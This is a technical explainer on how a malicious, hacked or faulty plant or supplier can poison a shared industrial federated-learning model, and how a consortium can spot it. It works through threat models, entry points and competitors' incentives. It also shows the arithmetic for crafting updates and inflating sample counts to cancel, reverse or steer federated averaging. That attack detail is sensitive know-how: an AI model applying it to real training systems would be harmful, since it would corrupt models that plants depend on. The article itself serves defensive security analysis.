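# Poisoned updates in industrial federated learning: how one plant or supplier can corrupt a shared model

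## How plants and suppliers train a model together

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several participants, who keep their own data and share only changes to the model. In industry, the participants are plants, suppliers or devices on the shop floor. A central server combines their changes and sends the improved model back to all of them. Every participant can therefore alter a model that the others rely on, and the server cannot directly see the data behind any change. A participant that is malicious, hacked or faulty can send a poisoned update, which is a change that makes the shared model worse for everyone who uses it.

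McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, and phone keyboards remain its best-known use. Manufacturers adopted it later and on a much smaller scale.

### Why firms share a model and not their data

Circuit-board inspection is the best-documented factory case. At the Siemens electronics plants in Amberg and Erlangen, an automated optical inspection station on each line checks boards for misplaced components and poor solder joints. The stations missed some faults and raised false alarms. According to Siemens' *General, yet specific* (2026), the plants' engineers first reduced these errors with a model trained on process data from the whole line. That model worked only for the board variants in its training data, so the engineers had to adapt it for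 each new variant, line and site. Federated learning let the two plants train a more general model together.

Predictive maintenance means forecasting a machine's failure from readings such as vibration and temperature. Any one site has few failures to learn from, and a small firm may have almost none. *Design Considerations and Guidelines for Implementing Federated Learning in Smart Manufacturing Applications* (Bharti, McGibney and O'Gorman, 2022) describes firms with similar equipment pooling their failure patterns through a shared model. It also describes equipment makers that want to learn from the machines they have sold, but whose customers will not share the data.

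Intrusion detection on plant networks poses a similar problem. The operational technology (OT) network connects the controllers that run the machines, and a break-in may show up only as unusual traffic. Break-ins are rare at any one site, and sharing traffic records would show outsiders how the control network is laid out. Dehlaghi-Ghadim, Markovic and colleagues worked on this task with the Swedish firm Westermo Network Technologies in *Federated Learning for Network Anomaly Detection in a Distributed Industrial Environment*.

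In each case more data would help, but the owners have reasons not to pool it. Hegiste's doctoral thesis from Kaiserslautern, *Federated Learning Strategies for Enhanced Quality Inspection Processes in Manufacturing Industry* (2026), lists competition, trade secrets and uncertainty about what a recipient would do with the data. A supplier that shares its defect images with a customer also reveals something about how its process works. Siemens adds legal reasons. Export controls can cover production data for goods with both civilian and military uses, and in a listed company even the timestamps on the line can amount to insider information, because they reveal throughput. Volume is another reason, since industrial cameras can produce terabytes a day.

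Bharti and colleagues warn that even when data stays on site, an outsider can sometimes reconstruct it from model updates. The software at the Siemens plants therefore adds random noise to what it uploads.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. A typical round runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current shared model to the participants. For the very first round, Hegiste starts from a model that already has general image features from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.
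2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each participant sends the result to the server. In Hegiste's set-up the participant tests the model after every pass on data it has held back, and sends the best version instead of the last one.
4. The server combines the results into a new shared model.
5. The server sends the new model out, and the next round begins.

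Before training starts, the participants have to agree on the model's architecture, a common list of class labels and how often to combine their updates. In Hegiste's system, participants report how well the shared model did on their own test data, and the server ends training once the average passes an agreed threshold. The decision to stop therefore depends on figures that the participants supply themselves.

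A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them. A participant's update is the change to these parameters that it proposes after local training. If w is the old shared model and wₖ is participant k's version after local training, its update is Δₖ = wₖ − w. "Update" can also mean the gradient (the direction and size of the correction) from which the participant computes that change.

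The most common way of combining updates is federated averaging:

new model = old model + sum over all participants of (weight × update)

or, in symbols,

w_new = w + Σₖ pₖ Δₖ, with pₖ = nₖ / n

Here nₖ is the number of training examples that participant k holds and n is the total across the participants in that round, so the weights pₖ add up to one. Many papers, including Hegiste's thesis, write the rule as a weighted average of the participants' models. This is equivalent because, when the weights add up to one, the weighted average of the models w + Δₖ is w plus the weighted average of the Δₖ.

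Suppose three plants hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One parameter stands at 2.00, and the plants propose to change it by +0.10, +0.20 and −0.50. The combined change is 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.07, and the new value is 2.07. The server does the same for every other parameter. The formula doesn't account for the quality of an update, and the server also has to trust each plant's reported image count, nₖ, because it never sees the data.

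### A few plants or a great many devices

Federated learning has two main settings, and much of the research on attacks and defences fits one better than the other. The participants are organisations or sites in cross-silo federated learning, and phones, sensors or other small machines in the cross-device setting. The figures below come from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the standard reference for the field. The row on who runs the server also draws on Bharti and colleagues.

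| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Typically 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Who takes part in a round | Normally everyone | A sample, typically 50 to 5,000 devices |
| How often each one takes part | Can be every round | Probably once per training task |
| Can the server address one participant? | Yes, each has an identity | No |
| Who runs the server | A member, the equipment maker or an outside platform | Usually the company behind the devices |

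Most collaboration between plants and suppliers is cross-silo, and the groups can be very small. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the minimum at two organisations, the number of plants in the Siemens system. Hegiste argues that with so few participants, all of them need to take part in every round for training to converge reliably. This helps security because the server can match each update to its sender, unless encryption hides the individual updates. It also increases the risk from a bad participant, who is present in every round and makes up a sizeable share of the group.

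It is less settled who should run the server than in the cross-device case. Competing firms may not want a rival in charge. Bharti and colleagues suggest a neutral third party, or the equipment maker, who might bear the cost in return for a copy of the finished model. They also consider having the firms exchange updates directly, without a server, but agreement then takes longer and competitors may be able to see each firm's update. Siemens uses a platform run by an outside software company, Katulu, which combines the two plants' updates in a public cloud.

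Factories can also use cross-device training, for instance among identical machines at many sites, each with a small computer attached. The hardware limits what this training can do. When Bharti and colleagues trained a small neural network across three Raspberry Pi computers with 2 GB of memory each, training used almost 60% of the memory and more than 85% of the processor.

### Honest differences between plants

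Heterogeneity means differences between participants' data that are not caused by tampering. *Addressing Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Legler, Hegiste and colleagues, 2024) describes it as variation in the distribution, quality and volume of data across production sites. Many papers call such data "non-IID", meaning that the participants' examples are not independent draws from one common source.

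Amberg and Erlangen make similar products, but their lines have different configurations, temperature profiles and local conditions. Siemens and Katulu's *Federated Learning in Industry* (2023) says the lines also differ in the make, model and generation of their machines, and that a board may carry from 50 to 1,500 components. Materials vary with the product. A research project that SMT007 Magazine covered avoided much of this variation by using data from several customers of one inspection-machine maker, all of whom owned the same machine.

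Defect rates also differ between plants, and federated averaging does not adjust for them. Two plants with 50,000 inspected boards each get equal weight, even if one has a defect rate of 0.1% and the other 2%. The first would have 50 defective boards to learn from, and the second 1,000.

Participants can use the same label for different things. In one of Hegiste's experiments, three participants trained a model to judge USB ports and shared a class for faulty ones. One participant's faulty ports had stickers imitating manufacturing defects, another's had damage from pliers, and the third's had rust. In a second experiment, four participants classified windshields on model truck cabins, and each participant's data lacked one windshield type. Training on data without examples of a class tends to push a model away from predicting that class. An honest plant's update can therefore look much like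 an attempt to suppress the class, which is the main difficulty in screening updates by how unusual they are.

Siemens is working on a version in which the plants share only the parameters that capture common fault patterns and keep the rest local. This would reduce the compromises of using one model for every plant.

### The vocabulary of bad updates

Gradient poisoning, the broadest term, covers any corruption of the updates sent to the server, whether it starts in the training data or in the update itself.

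Data poisoning means corrupting the data or labels from which a participant computes its update. The training software still runs correctly. In label flipping, a simple form of data poisoning, someone gives training examples the wrong class, for example by marking defective parts as good. Model poisoning means altering the update itself before the participant sends it, so the result need not correspond to any data.

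Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's performance in general. A targeted attack lowers it on chosen classes, such as one type of solder fault, and may leave the overall accuracy almost unchanged. A backdoor attack makes the model fail only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a particular mark on the part.

A Byzantine participant, a term from distributed computing, is one that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. An intruder or a miscalibrated sensor can make a participant Byzantine, and a defence against Byzantine participants does not need to distinguish between the two.

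### How far industrial use has got

The Siemens system is running on real production lines. Siemens and Katulu report that its recall, the share of real faults it catches, rose from 77% to 95%, and that its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 84% to 98%. The conditions were favorable because both plants belong to the same company and gave Katulu their initial data to develop the first model. Competing suppliers could not count on either advantage. In Siemens' 2026 account, the Chinese plants are still future sites, and the version with partly local parameters is still in the laboratory, with plant trials and a commercial software service to follow.

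Pilots and testbeds are more common. Hegiste's USB ports and truck cabins come from demonstration facilities, and one of the three USB participants stood in for an outside partner. *Federated learning for network anomaly detection and visual quality control* (Hittmeyer, Specht and colleagues, 2026) covers OT network traffic and visual inspection across several smart factories at different locations. On the network task, federated training improved the balance between catching rare events and avoiding false alarms. On inspection, the federated model performed nearly as well as one trained on all the data in one place, while models trained at a single site fitted that site too closely. Rachinger, Thielen and colleagues (2025) worked on false alarms in solder joint inspection, and I-Connect007's *Training AI Together* describes how that project used data from multiple companies.

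Much of the remaining evidence comes from simulation. *A Federated Learning Framework for Data-Sovereign Predictive Maintenance in Distributed Smart Manufacturing* (Ahmmed, 2026) simulated factories by splitting one public dataset, AI4I 2020, into parts. The resulting model reached an accuracy of 97.17%, but its precision was only 0.60 and its recall 0.50. These figures imply that about 34 in every 1,000 records were failures, and that the model detected 17 of them, missed 17 and raised about 11 false alarms. A model that never predicted a failure would have been about 96.6% accurate. A preprint of the work from the month before, *A Federated Learning Framework for Privacy-Preserving Predictive Maintenance in Distributed Smart Manufacturing* (2026), reported a recall of 0.98 on the same dataset. The two recall figures are too far apart to rely heavily on either.

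Hegiste criticises the common practice of splitting one dataset because an even split removes the differences and imbalances found in data from different factories. An even split also removes much of what makes a poisoned update hard to recognise.

Adoption is also limited outside manufacturing. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects and concluded that adoption "remains limited in practice", often for organisational reasons. The interviewees came mostly from healthcare, finance and research, so the finding applies to factories only by analogy, but the small number of running industrial systems also suggests limited adoption there.

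Security also needs more work. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) still lists robust defences against attacks among the things that federated learning needs to develop. When Siemens and Katulu published their white paper in 2023, Katulu had yet to deliver monitoring that could detect poisoned data across sites. Hegiste does not address the problem, and assumes either that all participants are trustworthy or that a secure framework, such as the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, handles their identities.

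## Listing who could send a bad update, and from where

A threat model lists who might damage a system, what they want and what they can do. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) sorted poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim, knowledge and capability. The table turns their scheme into questions for a consortium of plants. Some of the answers are different in a factory, because they were mainly thinking of large services such as phone keyboards.

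| Question | Possible answers | Typical answer in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| What is the aim? | Worse performance in general, on chosen classes, or only on inputs with a trigger | With two labels, good and defective, either more missed defects or more false alarms |
| Does the sender know the shared model? | Not at all, or every parameter | Whoever runs the plant's training computer receives every version |
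| Does it know the combining rule? | Yes or no | Yes, if the members agreed on it |
| Whose data does it know? | Only the data it controls, or everyone's | Its own plant's, though a contractor may know several plants' |
| What can it alter? | Training data only, or the update itself | Depends on where it has access |
| How often can it act? | Once before training, or repeatedly | Possibly in every round |

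It is safest to assume that the sender knows the combining rule. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms, all of which offer federated averaging, so even a guess would often be right. Seeing the other participants' updates is much harder. Chen and colleagues point out that a sender who wanted to see them first would have to wait for the slowest honest participant, and might then miss its own upload deadline. That obstacle is smaller if the firms exchange updates directly, without a server.

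Data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning because the sender can only produce updates that some set of data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to x is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but a sender who can edit the update directly could send 50 instead.

A sender can alter data or updates, know the model or not, and act once or repeatedly, which makes eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of them practical. In one, the sender corrupts data once, before training, without knowing the model. In the other, the sender has broken into the device, knows the model and alters updates round after round. They rule out repeated data poisoning by someone who cannot see the current model, because that person has nothing to adapt to. They also rule out data poisoning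 by someone who can see the model, because on a phone that person has already broken in and could alter updates instead, which is the stronger attack.

This reasoning doesn't fully apply to a plant. A quality engineer may have permission to correct labels and read the model's test results, but not to touch the training software. That engineer could change the labels from week to week as the model changes, so a plant should keep repeated data poisoning on its list.

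Plants in a consortium normally all take part in every round, so the consortium lacks the protection that random sampling gives cross-device training. If the server samples a tenth of the devices each round, a given device has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part five times in a row. Chen and colleagues also consider a server that picks 10 of 100 devices. An attacker would have to control about 70 of them to be 99% sure of having at least four in a round.

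### The path of an update

Imperatrice and Romano's *Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) traces an update through a plant network using the Purdue model, a standard scheme that divides such networks into levels, from sensors at the bottom to office systems at the top. In their design, devices just above the sensors train the model, and the server sits in a buffer zone between the plant and the office network. Firewalls along the way can monitor the connection but cannot tell what the update contains. The paper is about leaks of private data, but the firewalls cannot recognise a poisoned update either.

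Only data poisoning is possible at the sensor. A camera that has slipped out of position or a vibration sensor that has drifted will pair wrong inputs with correct labels. Someone can also do this deliberately. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) calls this clean-label poisoning and describes it as harder to detect than attacks that also change the labels. A second inspector who checks only the labels would miss it.

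The labelling station, where an operator or an automatic rule decides which parts count as defective, also allows only data poisoning. An insider could flip labels, but so could an operator with no interest in the model who passes borderline boards to meet a yield target.

The local database holds both the readings and their labels, so someone with write access can poison far more examples than a labeller could in a shift. Duplicating records also raises the plant's weight in the average. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) note in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that a participant can easily inflate this weight by cloning its dataset.

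An edge gateway is a small computer that connects machines to the wider network. If it only forwards readings, an intruder can poison the data. If it also trains the model, the intruder can alter the update itself, so the plant should list the gateway as an entry point for model poisoning.

The training software always allows model poisoning. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious participant can change the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and can also replace the finished update. If one vendor supplies this software to every plant, a single bad release could reach them all. Similarly, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, an insider at a phone app's developer might reach a large share of the devices, but could probably control the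 server too.

An attacker can reach several of these points through a maintenance contractor's remote access. An account for calibrating cameras allows data poisoning, while an administrator's account on the training computer allows model poisoning. If the contractor serves several members of the consortium, one stolen password may give access to more than one plant.

An attacker on the network link between the plant and the server could replace an update, which is model poisoning, or delay it. Imperatrice and Romano protect the link in their testbed with an encrypted tunnel and with certificates that both ends must present. These measures stop outsiders from changing an update on the way, but the certificates only prove who sent it, so a hacked plant with a valid certificate can still send a bad update.

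Some plants may use an aggregator to combine updates from several machines before sending a single one to the central server. Whoever controls the aggregator can carry out model poisoning by altering the combined update. Combining updates also makes an honest mistake harder to trace, because the central server never receives the faulty machine's update separately.

An attacker who controls the central server can change the shared model directly, without sending a poisoned update. Checks that run on the server offer no protection against this attacker.

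Some industrial designs treat the server as a privacy risk. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) assumes a server that follows the rules but may try to learn the plants' secrets, and uses secure aggregation to hide individual updates from it. A threat model limited to this risk would omit participants that send bad updates. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system for detecting intrusions on oilfield networks, includes compromised sites. It also explains that hiding updates conflicts with the standard defences against such sites, which need to read each update unencrypted.

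### Malicious, compromised and faulty senders

A malicious sender intends the damage, and may be a competing supplier or an insider acting against the wishes of an honest firm. A compromised sender is an honest firm whose systems an intruder controls. A faulty sender causes damage by accident, through a drifting sensor, swapped labels or a wrong unit.

The server may receive exactly the same update from an honest mistake, an insider or an intruder. Suppose the consortium codes good parts as 0 and defective parts as 1, and one plant reverses the codes by mistake. Its software then trains on the same examples as it would if an insider or an intruder had flipped every label. If the settings and the random choices during training are also the same, the resulting updates are identical. Shejwalkar and colleagues make the general point that a system for detecting bad updates cannot distinguish an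 untargeted attack from an arbitrary failure.

Faults can also resemble more selective attacks. A plant that stops recording one type of solder defect can look like a targeted attacker, because it creates the same kind of gap as the missing windshield types in Hegiste's experiment. A plant can even create something like a backdoor by accident. If every good part in its images carries the same inspection stamp, the model may learn to pass anything with that stamp.

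The server has little information to tell these cases apart. Fung and colleagues assume it has no trusted test set to check updates against. Honest updates also vary from round to round, because training uses small random batches of examples. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, warn that differences between participants' data give attackers more opportunity and weaken robust aggregation.

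The cause still matters once someone has found the bad update. The consortium would want a faulty plant to fix its equipment, a hacked one to shut out the intruder, and a malicious one to leave. An attacker, unlike a drifting sensor, may also adapt to a new defence.

### What competitors stand to gain

A supplier can damage a shared model without harming itself, as *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) shows. The supplier knows what distortion it added to its own update. When the shared model comes back, it can subtract its share of the distortion and keep a clean private copy, while its competitors use the damaged one.

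Their simplest model has N firms and a single round. Each firm uses its own data to estimate the same unknown value and sends its estimate to a server, which returns the average. A firm's reward is

reward = average squared error of the other firms − λ × its own squared error

The number λ is larger for firms that care more about their own accuracy than about harming others. Each firm can add random noise or a shift to what it sends. It can also decide how much to rely on the shared average versus its own data.

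In a Nash equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Dorner and colleagues found no such equilibrium in which the firms' distortions stay finite. If one of N firms adds noise with an average squared size of α², the error of a competitor that trusts the shared average rises by α²/N², while the firm's own error doesn't change. The firm therefore always gains by adding more noise, as long as the others give the shared average any weight. While the noise is finite, the others do better by giving the average some weight than by ignoring it. At least some firms would therefore keep adding noise until the collaboration became useless.

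The outcome is much better if there is a limit to how much firms can lie, for instance because a wildly wrong update would expose them. Dorner and colleagues also analysed noise with a maximum size. Every firm then adds as much as it can, but collaboration still helps. If there are ten firms and the maximum noise is as large as the typical error of one firm working alone, their formula puts each firm's squared error at 18% of what it would be alone, compared with 10% if everyone were honest. With three firms, the figures are 50% and 33%.

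To make honesty pay, Dorner and colleagues propose that firms pay according to how far their updates lie from the average:

payment = C × (own squared distance from the average − mean squared distance of the other firms)

The constant C sets the size of the payments. A negative result means the firm receives money, and the payments always add up to zero. Suppose three plants propose 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 for one parameter. The average is 1.4, and the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.36. With C = 1, the third plant pays 0.26, the first receives 0.04 and the second receives 0.22.

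A firm that adds noise gains α²/N² and expects to pay an extra C × α² × ((N − 1)² − 1)/N². Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if C is greater than 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three firms and 1/80 for ten. No value of C works for two firms, because both are always equally far from their average and the payments cancel.

The scheme also requires firms to value model errors in money. Where they can't, Dorner and colleagues suggest that the server send a noisier model to any firm whose update looks suspicious. They later corrected this result, after an attempt to check the proofs with a language model revealed a missing assumption. A firm that relies entirely on its own data loses nothing when it receives a worse shared model, so the threat doesn't deter it. The corrected version works only for firms that want at least some benefit from the collaboration, which excludes a saboteur who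 joined only to do harm.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, in training over many rounds, high enough payments can make the noise a firm adds as small as desired. The proof covers random noise that the firm plans in advance, on models with a simple, bowl-shaped loss. It doesn't cover a firm that steadily pushes the model in one direction, for example by flipping labels.

They then tested the payments on neural networks, which do not meet the proof's conditions. In one test, the participants were 3,597 people who had each written sample characters, and a third of them added noise. Without payments, participants gained by adding noise, but once the price was high enough, they did best by adding almost none. At the highest price reported, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.006, measured in units of the model's loss. Strong noise raised the loss by 0.042. On a second task, judging the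 sentiment of tweets, the corresponding payment was 0.034. Replacing the average with a median did not remove the incentive to add noise, because participants could do as much damage by adding more of it.

These payments would be harder to justify between plants. In the example above, the third plant pays 0.26 whether it is lying or has a different production line. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that honest participants can owe large payments when data is uneven, and that those with unusual data may decide not to join. Colluding firms could also pull the average towards themselves and so reduce what each pays.

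Firms can have a reason to distort their updates even when they don't compete. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, studied participants who care only about their own accuracy but have different data. In one example, four participants train a model with a single parameter, and the best compromise between them is 1.25. The first participant would prefer 0. By tripling its gradients, it moves the result to about 0.94 and cuts its loss from 1.56 to 0.88. The third participant would prefer 2, and its loss rises from 3.69 to 5.39. A plant with unusual data could be tempted to exaggerate in the same way, even if the same company owned all the others. When many participants do this at once, the paper finds, everyone ends up with a larger error. It too proposes payments as a remedy.

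A firm may also contribute less than it could. *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026) models firms that train together and then compete for customers. Each firm decides how much artificial data to generate to fill gaps in its own, knowing that a better shared model also helps its rivals. The stronger the competition, the less data the firms generate and the lower their combined benefit. A plant might similarly leave out images of a rare fault that took years to understand. Withholding data resembles the noise in Dorner and colleagues' model, since hiding a random part of one's data also makes an update less precise. Raj and colleagues describe a more extreme case, the free-rider, which sends random or nearly worthless updates to receive the model without doing the work.

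A competitor could degrade the shared model without causing an obvious failure. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that should reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Its owner has no way of knowing that 85% was possible and may take the lower figure as the best available.

The studies of incentives use mathematical models and tests on public images or text. They explain where a motive could come from, but they don't measure how often real firms act on it. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk among organisations with contracts and professionally maintained software.

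### Fake identities

A sybil is one of several false identities that a single attacker controls. If the server treats each identity as a separate participant, the attacker gains influence with each new one. Fung and colleagues consider any system that lets participants join and leave freely vulnerable to sybils. In their test, two sybils among ten honest participants could almost erase one class from the model.

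Fake participants are easy to add to an open system. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) explains that an attacker can simulate many phones on one computer, but must get past a real device's security to take it over. Researchers therefore often assume that more than 10% of participants are malicious when they study fakes, but less than 1% when they study hacked devices. Fakes have no real data, which limits the damage they can do. The paper also examines a mixed attack, in which the attacker hacks a few real devices and uses their data to make many fakes more convincing.

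A consortium can make sybils much harder to create by requiring each member to sign a contract, name a responsible person and pass an identity check before receiving a certificate. An attacker would then need a fake company that could pass the same process. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume this kind of protection is already in place.

But a contract doesn't settle how many participants one member may register. If every production line or machine counts separately, and the plant issues the certificates itself, a dishonest administrator could register lines that don't exist. Subsidiaries raise the same problem. The consortium can limit this problem by fixing each company's total weight in advance, however many devices it connects. This also removes the benefit of inflating the number of training examples.

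### A list to start from

The table below gives common combinations for a consortium to adapt. Most of the signs can have an innocent explanation, so they justify a closer look but do not prove an attack.

| Sender | Entry point | Capability | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with a drifting sensor or wrong units | Sensor or gateway | Data poisoning by accident | Readings shift after maintenance or differ from a reference instrument |
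| Plant with swapped or careless labels | Labelling station | Data poisoning by accident | A second inspector disagrees with a sample of the labels |
| Insider at an honest plant | Labelling station or local database | Data poisoning, possibly of one class | Bulk edits, or a defect rate that no longer matches scrap and repair records |
| Competing supplier | Its own training software | Model poisoning in every round | Updates that are unusually noisy or that retraining on the stated data does not reproduce |
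| Supplier seeking more influence | Local database or training software | Duplicate data or exaggerated updates | More training examples than parts produced, or updates that are always larger than expected |
| Supplier holding back | Local database or training software | Missing data or nearly worthless updates | Known faults never appear in its data, or its updates do not improve the model |
| Intruder at a hacked plant | Gateway, training software, plant-level aggregator or contractor's account | Data or model poisoning, depending on access | Unfamiliar log-ins, altered software or a sudden change in the plant's updates |
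| Outsider on the network | Network link | Replacing or delaying updates if the link is unprotected | Failed certificate checks, or late and missing updates |
| Member with fake identities | Registration of participants | Extra weight in the average | Several participants send unusually similar updates or have no matching equipment |
| Intruder or insider at the platform operator | Central server | Direct changes to the shared model | The model sent out does not match a recalculation from the stored updates |

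## Working out how far one participant can move the model in one round

A participant's influence in one round depends on its weight in the average and on how large an update it can send. Call its weight p, so the other participants' weights add up to 1 − p. If h is the weighted average of the others' updates and b is the update from the participant in question, federated averaging gives

combined update = (1 − p) × h + p × b

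If the participant had sent an honest update a instead, the combined update would have been (1 − p) × h + p × a. The difference between the two results is the damage done in that round:

shift = p × (b − a)

Suppose five plants hold equal amounts of data, so each has a weight of 0.2. For one parameter, four honest plants propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4. The table shows what the fifth plant can do.

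| Fifth plant's update | Average of all five | Effect on the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Moves as the honest plants intend |
| −4 | 0 | Does not move |
| −9 | −1.0 | Moves just as far in the wrong direction |
| 1,000 | 200.8 | Moves about 200 times too far |

An update of −4 wastes the round by leaving the model unchanged, while an update of −9 makes the model worse. The value of 1,000 could come from a fault, such as software that sends a number in the wrong unit.

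A participant's weight limits how far it can shift the model only if something else limits the size of its update, b. Federated averaging sets no such limit, so a participant with a small weight can make up for it by sending a larger update. For example, if 99 of 100 equally weighted plants each send an update of +1, the remaining plant can cancel them by sending −99, which makes the average 0, or reverse them by sending −199, which makes the average −1.

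### Why no choice of fixed weights helps

Rearranging the first formula gives the update that produces any chosen result u:

b = (u − (1 − p) × h) / p

For the five plants this is 5u − 4, which gives −4 for a result of 0 and −9 for a result of −1.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine participant can make any linear rule return whatever it chooses, and can therefore stop training from converging. A linear rule multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero number and adds up the results. As in the formula above, the sender takes the result it wants, subtracts what the others contribute and divides by its own weight. The server could prevent this by setting the sender's weight to zero, but it would first have to know which participant was bad.

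Adjusting the size of the server's step doesn't help either. In some systems, including the one in *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the server multiplies the combined update by a learning rate before applying it. A rate of 0.5 would halve the honest plants' progress, but a malicious sender could compensate by doubling the result it aims for.

The same arithmetic applies to each parameter, so a sender that can edit its whole update can choose the whole model, including one that works normally except on a few kinds of part.

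The lemma matters in practice because 11 of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues examined offer no guarantee against poisoned updates. *BRFID*, a 2026 paper on detecting network intrusions, points out that federated averaging assumes participants act in good faith and has no way to discount a hostile update. The paper rejects that assumption for intrusion detection, where some of the machines on the network are likely to be compromised.

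Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine participant knows everyone else's updates. A real plant would usually have to guess them. If the fifth plant expects the others to average 1.0 and sends −4, but they actually average 1.2, the averaged update is 0.16 instead of the intended 0. In general, the result misses its target by (1 − p) times the error in the guess. The plant can base its guess on the honest update its own data would give, which works best when the plants have similar data. Guessing also becomes easier late in training, when honest updates are small.

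A sender that only wants to wreck the model doesn't need to guess the others' updates accurately. An update of −1,000 takes the average to about −199 whether the others propose 0.9 or 1.2. A faulty participant can do similar damage with no knowledge at all. In the conference version of their paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues list software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of failure, alongside deliberate attacks.

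The proof applies only to linear rules. Nonlinear rules, such as the median, can limit how far a single update moves the result.

### How declared data changes the weight

The five plants have equal weights only if they report equal amounts of data. Suppose instead that four plants report 10,000 samples each and the fifth reports 60,000. The total is 100,000, so the fifth plant holds 60% of the average. If the honest plants still average 1.0, its update of −4 now produces

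0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−4) = −2.0

With equal weights, the same update only cancelled the round. The fifth plant can now cancel the round with −0.67, which is smaller in size than any of the honest updates, and reverse it with −2.33 instead of −9. A server that looks only for unusually large updates could easily miss the −0.67 update.

To get a share s of the weight in the average, a participant has to report s/(1 − s) times as many samples as all the others together. In this example, reporting 40,000 samples would give the fifth plant half of the weight, and reporting 360,000 would give it 90%.

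In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021), Shi, Wan and colleagues distinguish two ways of misreporting the number of samples. A participant with a normal amount of data can claim to have far more, or one with very little can claim a normal amount. They tested the second because a claim much larger than everyone else's would attract attention.

One test had 20 participants training an image classifier. Honest participants trained on 2,500 images each and dishonest ones on only 100, but the server gave all of them equal weight. With eight dishonest participants, 40% of the weight went to updates trained on about 2.6% of the data. Accuracy fell by 20%, even though the server used rules designed to filter out bad updates. The dishonest participants' updates were poor because they had trained on so little data, not because they had altered any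 images or labels. Under the same rules, flipping labels or reversing updates lowered accuracy by only 2% to 5%.

Eight colluding plants out of 20 is a lot, and the test doesn't measure what one plant could do alone. But it suggests that a supplier with hardly any data could weaken the shared model just by claiming to have a normal amount.

Fixed equal weights remove the incentive to exaggerate sample counts, but weighting by data can make training converge much faster, as Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2021) note in *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*. They also criticise earlier work on Byzantine participants for ignoring unequal amounts of data or assuming that the server already knows the right weights. One compromise is to cap the number of samples the server counts for each plant. With a cap of 20,000, the fifth plant's weight would fall from 60% to a third.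 In tests on cross-device systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each participant's dataset was a highly effective defence against data poisoning.

The 60,000 samples may also be real. A large plant that reports its sample count honestly has as much influence as a small one that falsely claims the same count, and an intruder who takes over the large plant gains that influence. The consortium should therefore work out each member's weight even when it trusts the reported counts.

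Weights also change when a participant misses a round. If two of the 10,000-sample plants fail to send an update and the server averages the rest, the fifth plant's share rises from 60% to 75%.

### Why data poisoning has less reach

Someone who can only corrupt a plant's data cannot choose b freely, because the update has to be one that some data would produce. Logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of one of two outcomes, shows how tight this limit can be. For one training example, its gradient is

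gradient = (prediction − label) × input

Let the label be 1 for a defective part and 0 for a good one, and let the input be a single measurement, such as a scratch 2 mm long. Early in training, the model gives the part a 0.5 probability of being defective. If the part really is defective, the correct and flipped labels give these gradients:

- Correct label: (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1
- Flipped label: (0.5 − 0) × 2 = +1

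Training moves the parameter opposite to the gradient, so with a step size of 1, the correct label produces an update of +1 and the flipped label produces an update of −1.

Now suppose each of the five plants takes one such step, and only the fifth has flipped its label. The average falls from 1.0 to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The parameter still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

The prediction always lies between 0 and 1, so it differs from the label by at most 1. With an input of 2, the update is at most 2 in either direction. The fifth plant cannot produce −4, let alone −9, by changing labels, and the average cannot fall below 0.4. Training on more examples in the same step does not raise this limit, because the plant averages their gradients.

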